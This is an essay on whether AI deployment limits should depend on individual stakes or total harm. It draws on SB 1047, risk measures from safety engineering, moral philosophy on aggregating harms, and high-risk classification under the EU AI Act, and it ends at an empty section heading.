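# Should limits on deploying AI depend on the stakes for one person or on total harm?

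## The question and three ways of measuring harm

Lawmakers who regulate artificial intelligence usually single out some systems for testing, record-keeping or refusal, and so far they have done this in two ways. Some rules depend on what a system decides. Anyone who runs software that marks exams, scores loan applications or sorts job candidates has extra duties, because one output can change somebody's life. Other rules depend on what harm a system could lead to. The developer of a very capable model has extra duties because the model might help someone build a weapon or bring down a power grid, even if nearly everybody uses it for harmless tasks such as rewriting a letter. These approaches rest on different ideas of what makes a harm serious, and they can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

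California publicly debated this question in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his message to the State Senate, Newsom (2024) presented the central issue as whether the threshold for regulation should depend on the cost of a model and the number of computations needed to develop it, or whether regulators should evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

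Newsom then made two objections. The first was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones, or more so, in which case the bill would give the public a false sense of security. Here he accepted that catastrophe was the thing to prevent and doubted only that cost and computing power were the right way to identify the models that could cause it. The second was that the bill took no account of whether a system works in a high-risk setting or "involves critical decision-making or the use of sensitive data", and that it put strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection goes further because it brings in a different kind of harm, the harm that a decision can do to the person it affects.

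State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, protested in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor had faulted it both for not going far enough and for going too far. Those criticisms are consistent, because a rule can miss small dangerous models and also burden large harmless ones. Newsom's complaint about basic functions is weaker. SB 1047 dealt with harms on the scale of mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and a model that can help with such an attack can still do so if it is also used to draft emails. Using the same model in a hiring tool matters a great deal to job applicants but has almost no effect on the risk to the power grid.

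### The parts of a threshold

A deployment threshold is any rule that makes permission to use an AI system depend on its risk. It has three parts, all of which were in SB 1047. The *trigger* is the test that decides which systems are subject to extra duties. In SB 1047, it covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and cost over $100 million. The *limit* is the level of risk above which nobody may use the system. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to use or release a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable one of the harms just described. The *evidence standard* sets who must show what, and with how much certainty, before a system counts as within its limit. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to test whether a model could cause such harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and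 hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

Writers on the subject use the word "threshold" for more than one of these parts, so they often misunderstand each other. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Newsom's request, uses the word for a trigger. It defines a threshold as a "simple decision rule" in which some quantity is compared with a set value and whoever exceeds that value comes under more scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses "risk threshold" for a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Its example is a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals doing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

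A measure that tracks risk poorly can still help decide which models to examine, even if it shouldn't decide which ones to release. Koessler and colleagues accept training compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but reject it as a test of whether to release one. Crude filters are tolerable partly because they can be applied early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, while a model's effect on the public can be measured only after release. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wants a threshold to be clear, measurable and verifiable, and to correlate with the risk or benefit in question. Those requirements are hard to meet together because the quantities that are easiest to measure early tend to track harm badly.

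Limits in AI law are mostly vague. Neither "unreasonable risk" nor the EU AI Act's requirement that the risk remaining in a high-risk system (one subject to strict duties because of its intended use, such as hiring) be acceptable includes a number. US aviation regulators, by contrast, say that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model, and the word "acceptable" alone is too vague for that. Developers of the most capable models have tended to use capabilities as a stand-in for risk, adding safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds this a poor fit for risks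 to fundamental rights, which tests of a model's performance do not reveal. For example, a model's score on a biology exam does not show whether a landlord will use it to turn away tenants unfairly.

Most rules of either kind set conditions on use rather than banning it. An employer may screen applicants by machine if it meets certain duties, and a developer may release a giant model if it has tested it and found the risk tolerable. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, classes such laws as risk regulation, the approach also used in food and drug safety and environmental protection. Regulators accept a technology for its benefits and try to reduce the damage, whereas a ban aims to prevent the harm entirely and liability law compensates people afterwards. She thinks this choice is not neutral, because a regulator who sets conditions has already decided that people should be using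 the system, and because harms to dignity, autonomy or equality fit poorly into a scheme that weighs risk against benefit. The EU AI Act prohibits a few practices outright, but legislators usually accept some risk in return for the benefits. Somebody then has to decide how much harm is too much, which requires a way of measuring it.

### Three measures

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI. *An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life* (Jonkman et al., 2003) collects about 25 measures, each a mathematical function of an event's probability and its consequences. Three of them are enough to describe most of the dispute about AI.

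**Expected loss to the worst-placed person** is p × h, where p is the chance that the system harms that person in a given year and h, the individual stakes, is how much they lose if it does. Dutch engineers use a version of this for accidental death. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, defines individual risk as the yearly probability of an accident multiplied by the probability that such an accident would kill the person concerned. The reason for limiting this risk is fairness, since nobody should carry a disproportionate share of the danger from an otherwise useful activity.

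**Aggregate harm** is n × p × h, where n is the number of people exposed. (If p and h differ from person to person, it is the sum of each person's p × h.) This can be very different from the per-person figure. The textbook gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. With 1,000 such cars on the road, the expected toll is one death in a hundred years. With 10 million, it is 100 deaths a year. The risk from each car is the same in both cases, and a buyer might reasonably accept it, but a transport minister might not accept 100 deaths a year.

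**The exceedance probability** is the chance that a single event causes a loss L of at least a chosen size L*, written P(L ≥ L*). Engineers usually count deaths and write P(N ≥ n). This measure is needed because an average doesn't show how large a single accident could be. Suppose one installation has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an accident that kills one person, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 100. Both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year, so a limit on aggregate harm treats them identically, even though only the second can kill 100 people at once.

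A limit on each person's risk does not close this gap either. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* (Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant, 2011), a study of Dutch flood policy, explains that one accident may still kill many people even where everyone's exposure is low. It adds that a vast number of small accidents can pass largely unnoticed, while one big accident can shock a nation. This is accurate about public feeling, but it is more debatable whether the shock is itself a reason to give large accidents extra weight.

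### A worked example

Consider three invented systems over one year. An AI exam marker grades 100,000 candidates and gives 1% of them a wrong grade, which does each of those candidates 100 units of harm. A writing tool has 500 million users and does each of them 0.001 units of harm, perhaps a few seconds of irritation. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that does 10 million people 1,000 units of harm each.

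| System | Expected loss to the worst-placed person | Aggregate harm | Chance of one event costing a billion units or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam marker | 1 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Writing tool | 0.001 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Frontier model | about 0.000125 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The frontier model's per-person figure is based on a disaster that is equally likely to strike anyone in a world of 8 billion people. If the disaster happens, each person has a 1 in 800 chance of being among the 10 million victims. Multiplying that by the 1 in 10,000 chance of the disaster and by the 1,000 units at stake gives 0.000125.

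The two measures rank the systems in opposite orders. A regulator who goes by the worst-placed person will start with the exam marker, whose figure is 8,000 times that of the frontier model. A regulator who goes by total harm will start with the frontier model, which does ten times as much expected damage as the marker. The writing tool comes second on both measures, and it does five times the marker's total harm even though no single user is harmed much. More data would not settle which regulator is right. Koessler and colleagues observe that the choice of a criterion for acceptable risk may reflect an ethical viewpoint, and that people rarely make it explicit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sensibly advises policymakers to pick the threshold that matches their purpose, but its category of "impact" thresholds covers both how many people use a model and whether they use it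 for matters such as employment, education and housing, without saying how to weigh one against the other.

The reversal is more robust in some cases than in others, because the per-person column assumes that errors and disasters fall evenly, and they may not. If all 1,000 wrong grades fell on a group of 5,000 candidates, say those who write in a second language, each of them would face a 20% chance of a wrong grade and an expected loss of 20. The aggregate would stay the same. If the disaster could hit only one known region of 10 million people, each resident's expected loss would be 0.1, still well below the marker's figure but a hundred times the writing tool's.

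The aggregate column depends heavily on the 1 in 10,000 probability. If that probability were one in a million, the frontier model's total would drop to 10,000 units, the lowest of the three. Nobody can check the yearly probability of an unprecedented disaster the way an exam board can check an error rate, by re-marking a sample of scripts, and Koessler and colleagues call present estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. A ranking by aggregate harm therefore depends mostly on the least reliable number in the table. That is a reason to use the measure carefully, but not to set the probability at zero, which would also be a guess.

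Unlike the other two columns, the last one depends on whether failures happen at the same time. Suppose a different exam marker makes no mistakes in 99 years out of 100 but gives every candidate a wrong grade in the other year. Each candidate's yearly chance of a wrong grade is still 1%, and the average yearly harm is still 100,000 units. But there is now a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing 10 million units. With the original marker, whose mistakes are unrelated, a loss even a tenth as large would practically never happen.

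All of these figures also depend on the baseline with which the AI system is compared. The table counts every wrong grade as a harm that the marker causes. If human examiners would have got 2% of the grades wrong, the machine reduces the number of wrongly graded candidates by 1,000, and its aggregate harm is minus 100,000 units. A candidate whom the machine marks wrongly but a human would have marked correctly is still worse off. Frontier models can be measured against a wider range of baselines. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. The last two baselines shift as new models are released. If each release need only be about as risky as the one before, total risk can rise a long way through increases that each look small.

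### Harm that does not add up

The measures so far all count losses to people. In *Beyond the individual*, a legal study of AI governance in Europe, Smuha (2021) argues that such a count always leaves out some of the harm. She defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts it by whose interest it is. When a biased facial recognition system leads to discrimination against a person of colour, that person suffers *individual harm*. *Collective harm* is the sum of the harm to everyone the system treats this way. People of any skin colour, including those the system never scans, also have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and damage to that interest is *societal harm*.

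Individual harm corresponds to p × h and collective harm to n × p × h. Societal harm does not correspond to the exceedance probability, even though Dutch engineers call the chance of an accident with many deaths "societal risk". A flood that drowns a thousand people is a very large collective harm in Smuha's sense, because it is measured by counting the deaths. Her societal harms are of a different kind. When officials rely on a system they cannot explain to allocate benefits or assess offenders, they become harder to hold to account, which weakens the rule of law even for people who never go to court. Similarly, campaigns that use personal data to manipulate voters undermine the integrity of the election even for people who saw none of the messages.

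Smuha argues that societal harm is not a sum of individual losses, because the interest harmed is a different one, held by society at large. One could object that societies consist of people, so we could count a small loss for every citizen who cares about fair elections and add up the losses. Perhaps that is possible in principle, but it doesn't answer her second point. A single use of a system seldom does societal harm, which tends to come from widespread or repeated use and often becomes visible only years later. When harm arises this way, it does not grow in proportion to the number of uses, and no single use has a fixed share of it.

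Relying on injured people to complain also works badly here. They may not know that a system has affected them. They may have consented to the use of their data, but their consent does not protect others who suffer the consequences. Or their own loss may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit even where the damage to society is large, which Smuha calls the threshold problem. In a hypothetical election with a margin of 10,000 votes, a campaign tool that wins over 100 voters by deceit would not change the result. Two hundred campaigns using similar tools could, but a regulator who assessed each tool separately by its effect on the result would clear them all.

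## Whether many small harms can outweigh one large one

To calculate total harm, a regulator has to add one person's loss to another's. If that is legitimate, enough trivial losses will outweigh a death, a conclusion many people find repugnant. Moral philosophers have argued about this since at least the 1970s, mostly through invented cases about headaches, scarce drugs and drowning swimmers. Their answers lead to different measures of harm.

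### The argument for adding

Norcross's *Comparing Harms* (1997) defends a form of the repugnant conclusion, that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent some finite number of minor headaches. The argument is a chain of comparisons. A sprained ankle is worse than a headache, but surely not worse than billions of headaches. A broken ankle is worse than a sprain, but enough sprains outweigh it. Further up the scale, some mutilation short of death would be worse than a single death if enough people suffered it. If "worse than" is transitive (whenever A is worse than B, A is also worse than anything B is worse than), then some number of headaches is worse than a death.

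One can block the argument by breaking the chain or by giving up transitivity. Breaking it at the top means holding that a single death is worse than any number of lesser misfortunes, including the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Norcross doubts that anyone who thinks about this can believe it. Without transitivity, someone choosing between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches might find each option worse than one of the others, and would then have no best choice.

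Norcross also argues from what people already accept. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would save many lives and make travel somewhat less convenient, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. He rejects eight possible differences between this case and killing someone to cure headaches. One is that nobody knows who the victims of faster traffic are. He replies that a governor who bombs the unidentified survivors of a disaster does no less wrong than one who lists their names first. Another is that the traffic deaths are not quite certain. He replies that few people would feel better about the headache killing if the victim instead had to play Russian roulette with a revolver that had a thousand chambers, only one of them empty.

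Norcross's weakest reply is to the objection that most people endangered by fast traffic also gain from it, unlike someone killed to relieve strangers' headaches. He answers that some victims gain nothing, such as people who never go near a car and die of the pollution. But those victims have the strongest grounds for complaint. The speed limit may show only that people accept small risks in return for benefits to themselves, which does not require adding up different people's losses.

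### Why the numbers might not count

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that five deaths are worse than one. He imagines owning a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. If he had no special concern for any of them, he would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance of survival, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty. The one person can reply "Worse for whom?" to the claim that five deaths would be worse. Each of the five would lose one life, just as the one person would, and nobody would lose five. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

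Taurek's argument relies on the principle that if someone may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, a bystander with no special obligations may save that arm too. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, asks whether the two cases might differ. One obvious difference is that the arm isn't the bystander's. People commonly think they may give their own interests extra weight, and this permission need not extend to someone choosing between two strangers.

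Taurek's article is most relevant to a public authority when it discusses a Coast Guard captain who can evacuate either the many people at the north end of a volcanic island or the few at the south. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to go north, because the ship belongs to all the islanders and each is owed a justification. If none of them knew beforehand where they would be when the volcano erupted, they could all agree to a policy of saving the most people, since it would give each the best chance of survival. The captain could then choose by numbers without treating anybody's death as less important. But if the southerners already know they live in the south, the policy isn't equally good for them, and Taurek thinks they could fairly refuse it.

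### Comparing people one at a time

Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is based on the idea that a policy must be justified to each person. On his account, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so the weak objections of a million people do not add up to a strong one.

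In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) retells Scanlon's best-known case, in which Jones is trapped under live transmission wires and in severe pain. Rescuers can free him at once by cutting off a World Cup match for twenty minutes, or wait an hour until the match ends. Scanlon concludes that they must free him at once, however many hundreds of millions are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

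Comparing people in pairs is harder to defend when the losses on both sides are large. If a lifeguard can reach either one swimmer or five, pairwise comparison gives a tie, which seems to call for a coin toss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many contractualists try to avoid this by treating the extra people as a tie-breaker, since one of the five can complain that a coin toss treats the case as if she were not there. But this works only when the complaints are tied. If either one person will suffer agony for a hundred years or a million people will each suffer it for a hundred years less a day, the single person's complaint is slightly stronger than any other. On a strict reading, we should then spare that person and leave the million to suffer. A contractualist can reply that the complaints are close enough to count as tied, but this concedes that losses of similar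 size may be added.

In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) builds a theory on that concession. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, is meant to explain both judgments. As *On Limited Aggregation* sets it out, everyone with something at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger the more the help would improve the person's life and the worse off they would be without it. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The principle requires satisfying the greatest sum of relevant claims.

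*Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2017) proposes a basis for the cut-off, which is that a person's claim counts only if one could sympathise with her wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can understand someone who would rather avoid a lifetime in bed than save a stranger's life, but hardly someone who would rather avoid a headache.

Norcross's chain is a problem for the principle. Suppose a broken leg is relevant to being bedridden, and being bedridden is relevant to death, but a broken leg is not relevant to death. Then a large enough group of bedridden people takes priority over one dying person, and a large enough group of people with broken legs takes priority over the bedridden, but the dying person takes priority over the people with broken legs. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, objects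 to this cycle and argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with it fails. Others still defend the middle position. Zhang (2024), for instance, argues for partial adding in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, starting from premises about what each individual is owed.

### Before the event or after it

These cases all specify who will be harmed, but regulators mostly deal with risk. Contractualists therefore have to decide whether to assess people's complaints by their prospects before the event (*ex ante*) or by how things turn out for them (*ex post*). Suikkanen notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that Scanlon originally defended the *ex post* version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he and most other contractualists now take the *ex ante* view or combine the two.

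In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends judging beforehand. The following case is adapted from that paper. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to make only one vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a limp. Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of none, so about 1,000 will die. Vaccine 3 completely protects 999,000 children but does nothing for the other 1,000, who can be identified in advance by a genetic peculiarity. Let a limp count as 5 units of harm and a death as 1,000.

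| | Total expected harm | Largest expected loss to any child beforehand | Largest loss to any child afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | 5,000,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Vaccine 2 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Vaccine 3 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Someone who adds up harm ranks Vaccines 2 and 3 equally and prefers both to Vaccine 1. If we judge the choice beforehand, Vaccine 2 is best because it improves every child's prospects, and Vaccine 3 is worst because it sacrifices children whose identities are already known. If we judge it afterwards, Vaccine 1 is best, because a child who dies has lost far more than any child with a limp.

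Frick defends Vaccine 2 by first considering one child. A guardian who cared only about that child would choose a 0.1% risk of death over the certainty of a limp. If this choice is right for one child, it should also be right for each of a million children, because it is made for each child's own sake and doesn't trade one child's interests for another's. This holds even though some of the million will almost certainly die.

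Fried objects to contractualism whether people judge a policy before or after they know how it will turn out. If they judge it beforehand by their own prospects, and the risks and benefits are spread evenly, each of them will choose whatever maximises total welfare, so contractualism recommends the same thing as adding up everyone's welfare. If they already know the outcome, somebody can veto almost any useful activity, since driving, building and vaccinating all kill someone eventually. Fried calls this "moral gridlock", a phrase borrowed from John Broome.

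Vaccine 3 is the natural reply to the first half of Fried's objection, because adding up harms and judging beforehand give different verdicts on it. Fried accepts that the two can diverge when risks are uneven, but thinks such cases are exceptional for bodily harm, since we usually don't know who is at greater risk. Her claim depends on what we know, so it becomes less true as prediction improves.

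A common reply to the second half is to judge certain harms by their outcomes and uncertain ones by people's prospects. Scanlon, who holds that Jones must be rescued, would allow building new transmission towers even though some workers will probably suffer as badly as Jones did, provided that the builders take adequate precautions and the workers consent. Fried thinks that the distinction between certain and uncertain harm cannot justify treating them so differently. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and 10 million people receive it, one can describe the same programme as imposing a tiny risk on each person or as causing ten expected deaths.

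The line also makes a policy's justification depend on what officials know. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* discusses a case of Michael Otsuka's in which officials know that a release over Florida will cause Bob Johnson of Boca Raton to lose a leg. If they knew only that one resident in a million would lose a leg, nobody could complain of more than a one-in-a-million risk. Learning Johnson's name would then make an acceptable release unacceptable, although he would lose his leg either way, so officials would have a reason not to find out who would be harmed.

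Joe Horton's article "Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk" (2017) argues that the underlying rule, that we should minimise the strongest individual complaint, gives implausible results whether we judge complaints before or after we know who is harmed. The vaccine example shows the problem with judging afterwards. A case of Sophia Reibetanz's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, shows the problem with judging beforehand. A hundred workers are in a field with a hidden mine that is certain to injure one of them seriously unless it is disarmed. Only Z can disarm it, and Z will catch pneumonia by doing so. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia, but each worker has only a one in a hundred chance of suffering it, so each worker's expected loss is a tenth of Z's. Under the rule, Z may therefore refuse, even though somebody will then certainly suffer the much greater harm.

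A defender can answer Horton by saying that personal complaints are only one part of morality, and that the number of people harmed can sometimes override them. This is plausible, but it makes numbers matter again, and the defender then has to explain when they may override a complaint. The commitment to individual reasons also doesn't settle whether to assess complaints before or after people learn who will be harmed. As Fried puts it, Jane is the same Jane when she agrees to a policy and when she wants to back out after learning that she is the unlucky one.

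### Being owed reasons

Some complaints do not depend on the size of a loss. Suppose a licensing board uses a procedure that is almost always right, and it correctly refuses an applicant. The board will not tell her why or hear an appeal. She has lost nothing she was entitled to, but she cannot check the decision or find out what to do differently next time. Contractualists can take her complaint seriously because they allow people to object to how a principle treats them as well as to what they lose under it.

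The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case that tests how much such objections weigh. City officials must remove hazardous waste. They can warn everyone to stay indoors, knowing that some people will ignore the warning and damage their lungs, or they can remove the waste secretly, which will hurt fewer people but give them no chance to avoid the harm. Rahul Kumar, a contractualist, thinks only the warning is defensible, because people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices, and officials who hide the danger are not treating them as responsible adults. If he is right, fair treatment can justify accepting more harm. The case doesn't show how much more, though, and fewer people would agree with him if secrecy saved a thousand lives.

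This argument supports procedural duties much better than it supports a limit on risk. A more accurate procedure does not answer the applicant's complaint, so the complaint does not imply an acceptable error rate. Once the officials have given adequate warning, they may go ahead with the removal. The two exceptions are bans on a method. If a procedure cannot produce reasons that the applicant could understand or contest, a duty to give reasons rules it out for that decision. A procedure that gives weight to something like race is also ruled out, because explaining this to her does not make it acceptable.

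Someone who favors adding up harms could say that being left uninformed is another small harm, which large savings might outweigh. Whether the duty withstands this objection depends on who owes it. Taurek thought that the Coast Guard captain owed the islanders a justification because the ship belonged to them, and that a private owner would not. By that reasoning, the duty is strongest for public bodies that distribute something to which everyone has an equal claim. Extending it to private lenders or employers requires a further argument that everyone has an equal claim to credit and work.

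### A tiny chance of killing millions

Suppose an activity carries the same 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of disaster as the frontier model in the earlier example, and the disaster would kill all 10 million victims. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, but if the risk is spread evenly over 8 billion people, each person's yearly risk is only 1 in 8 million.

Someone who adds up harm will treat this like an activity that kills 1,000 people every year, and allow it only if the total benefits are worth that. Weighing each person's risk against their benefit beforehand gives the same answer if everybody benefits equally, because multiplying both by 8 billion does not change which is larger. The two methods disagree when the benefits are uneven. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing from air travel and is killed by debris from a passing aircraft. Even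 beforehand, he faced a risk and got no benefit, so he could object to flying however small the risk was. The usual reply is that Jeb does gain from a broader principle that leaves everyone free to pursue their own way of life. This is convincing for falling debris, but less so for an activity that might kill 10 million people, because the principle would then have to allow a few people to endanger everyone.

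If we judge the activity after the harm has occurred, each victim has the strongest possible complaint, and no convenience to anyone else outweighs it. The activity is therefore forbidden unless the low probability of harm weakens the complaint. But an activity with the same chance of killing one person would be forbidden just as firmly, since ten million deaths are no worse for any one victim than a single death. Taurek would agree with this comparison, although his islanders could still agree in advance on a policy that gave each of them the best chance of survival.

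The implications of Voorhoeve's principle depend on whether claims are discounted for probability. If they are, a 1 in 8 million chance of death is a weak claim, perhaps no stronger than a claim to some minor convenience, so both claims are relevant and the principle works like simply adding them up. If they are not, minor conveniences never count against a death, so the principle leads back to gridlock.

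Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses widely spread risk to argue that many small harms can add up to outweigh a large one. He thinks most people would accept that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which amounts to five expected deaths. He thinks they would also accept that those risks are better than five million day-long headaches. It follows that one death is better than five million such headaches. A contractualist who judges before the outcomes are known will resist the first step, because no one in the large group can complain of more than a minute risk. That reply is consistent, but it means preferring five expected deaths to one.

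Contractualism has a further problem with disasters that kill everyone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, if humanity dies out, there are no future people to object to the principles that allowed it. The people alive at the time can object to their own deaths, but those objections don't cover whatever is bad about nobody existing afterwards.

### What each view implies for a threshold

Anyone who thinks harms can be added together should want a limit on total harm, with a trigger that accounts for how many people a system reaches. On this view, there is no separate limit on how much one person may lose, so a system that ruins a few lives may be acceptable if it helps enough other people.

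If harm is judged beforehand, the limit applies to each person's expected loss minus that person's expected gain. An average across all users would not be enough, because it could hide a group that bears most of the risk or gets none of the benefit. The evidence standard would also have to require developers to look for such groups. Otherwise, they could meet the limit by staying ignorant, like the officials in Florida.

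Judging risks afterwards is hard to turn into a numerical limit without forbidding nearly everything. In practice, it becomes a duty to take more precautions than cost-benefit analysis would justify. American safety and environmental law often imposes such a duty already. Keating defends it in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* because serious injury prevents people from pursuing almost any aim, whereas only some benefits matter that much. Bognar, in *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods*, argues against using contractualism for decisions about lockdowns, where cost-benefit analysis has traditionally been central. The disagreement matters most when the precautions themselves do serious harm, as closing schools or withholding a useful medicine can.

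Voorhoeve's principle suggests that a regulator should first disregard effects that are trivial beside the worst harm at stake, and then add up the rest. A few seconds' irritation for each of 500 million users would never count against a wrongly failed exam, but a large number of lost jobs might. Somebody would have to set the cut-off, which would change with the worst harm at stake.

According to the argument from fair treatment, the type of decision should determine when limits apply, and the duties to explain decisions and hear appeals should hold no matter how accurate the system is.

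None of these arguments implies that deaths matter more when they happen at the same time, so a limit on the chance of one very large loss needs another justification. The most promising one is that a society that loses ten million people at once may also lose the hospitals, institutions and trust it needs to recover, which would make the total harm greater than the deaths alone.

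## Setting thresholds by what a decision does to one person

The argument from fair treatment implies that extra duties should depend on the kind of decision an AI system helps to make. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, takes this approach. It lists uses such as marking exams, scoring borrowers and sorting job applications, and imposes duties on anyone who supplies or operates a system for them. Colorado passed a similar law that year, but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one.

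### Classifying three systems under the EU AI Act

A system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its purpose appears in Annex III. That annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, gives exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples of high-risk uses.

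Classification depends on the purpose intended by the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, explain how to identify that purpose. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance vendor, the Commission took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. None seems to have appeared by early December.

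The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft, a provider whose marketing encourages high-risk uses cannot avoid classification by forbidding those uses in its terms and conditions. This rule works well for specialised software, but less well for a general-purpose assistant that a recruiter happens to use for hiring.

Exam-marking software is on the list because grades can determine who gets into a course and what career they can follow. Software that grades essays for a school-leaving certificate is therefore high-risk however many it marks.

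A credit scorer is on the list because a low score can stop someone from getting a loan. The provider may first dispute whether its product is AI at all, since many lenders estimate the chance of default with logistic regression, a statistical method much older than today's machine learning. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, warns that people could read the Act's definition of an AI system as excluding simple methods like this one, and that developers might relabel their products as traditional software. The agency wants a broad reading because simple models can discriminate too. If the aim is to protect borrowers, the broad reading is better, since a wrongful refusal harms a borrower just as much whatever method produced it.

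A CV screener falls under the employment category of Annex III, which covers software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the draft, the main considerations are whether the system could limit access to work or lead to discrimination.

Small changes in what the software does can take it out of the high-risk category:

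| System | High-risk use | Similar use that may escape the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Exam marker | Grades the scripts | Flags, for human review, grades that depart from a teacher's usual pattern |
| Credit scorer | Estimates whether an applicant will repay | Detects financial fraud |
| CV screener | Ranks or rejects applicants | Finds duplicate applications |

Annex III excludes fraud detection. The other two uses in the right-hand column would have to qualify for an exemption under Article 6(3) of the Act.

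### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system that falls under Annex III but poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives as an example a system that does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. A provider can rely on the exemption if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares material for an assessment someone else will make.

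A system that profiles people can never use this exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work, their finances or their reliability. A credit scorer does this, as does a CV screener that rates applicants. It is less clear whether grading an anonymous exam script counts as profiling, but a system that marks exams would probably not qualify for the exemption anyway, because awarding a grade is neither a procedural nor a preparatory task.

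Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on a system's classification, because it doesn't change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it. This holds even if the system only advises and a person decides. Suppose a screening system ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications before choosing whom to interview. The recruiter chose every interviewee, but nobody looked at the other 950 applications. A lender whose staff approve each loan after seeing a score is in a similar position if they nearly always follow it.

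The Act requires human oversight as a safeguard for every high-risk system, and providers get no exemption for supplying it. That seems right, because the quality of oversight varies so much. FRA notes that people who oversee an AI system may rely on it too heavily or miss its mistakes. If having a reviewer were enough to remove a system from the high-risk category, providers would have a reason to appoint one but little reason to make sure the review was good.

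Preparatory tasks are harder to classify, because the person who makes the decision may never see what the software left out or got wrong. FRA's report gives the example of software that assesses an asylum seeker's language to help officials work out which country the person comes from. A provider could call this preparation, since an official still decides the claim. But if the software is biased against some dialect and the official does not correct the error, the applicant may lose the right to asylum. Software that selects or categorises information for a recruiter can do similar but less serious harm.

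Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, and they save a great deal of work by concluding that they do. The main check on them is publicity, because the Act as adopted in 2024 requires a provider that relies on the exemption to register its decision in an EU database. However, FRA points out that the rules limit transparency in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty or safety. The Commission can also delete any of the four conditions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that this is necessary to maintain protection. FRA wants the Commission to read the exemption narrowly and to watch how providers use it. If the Commission read it too narrowly, though, a small firm would have to document a tool that finds duplicate applications almost as thoroughly as one that rejects candidates.

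### Counting people when drawing up the list

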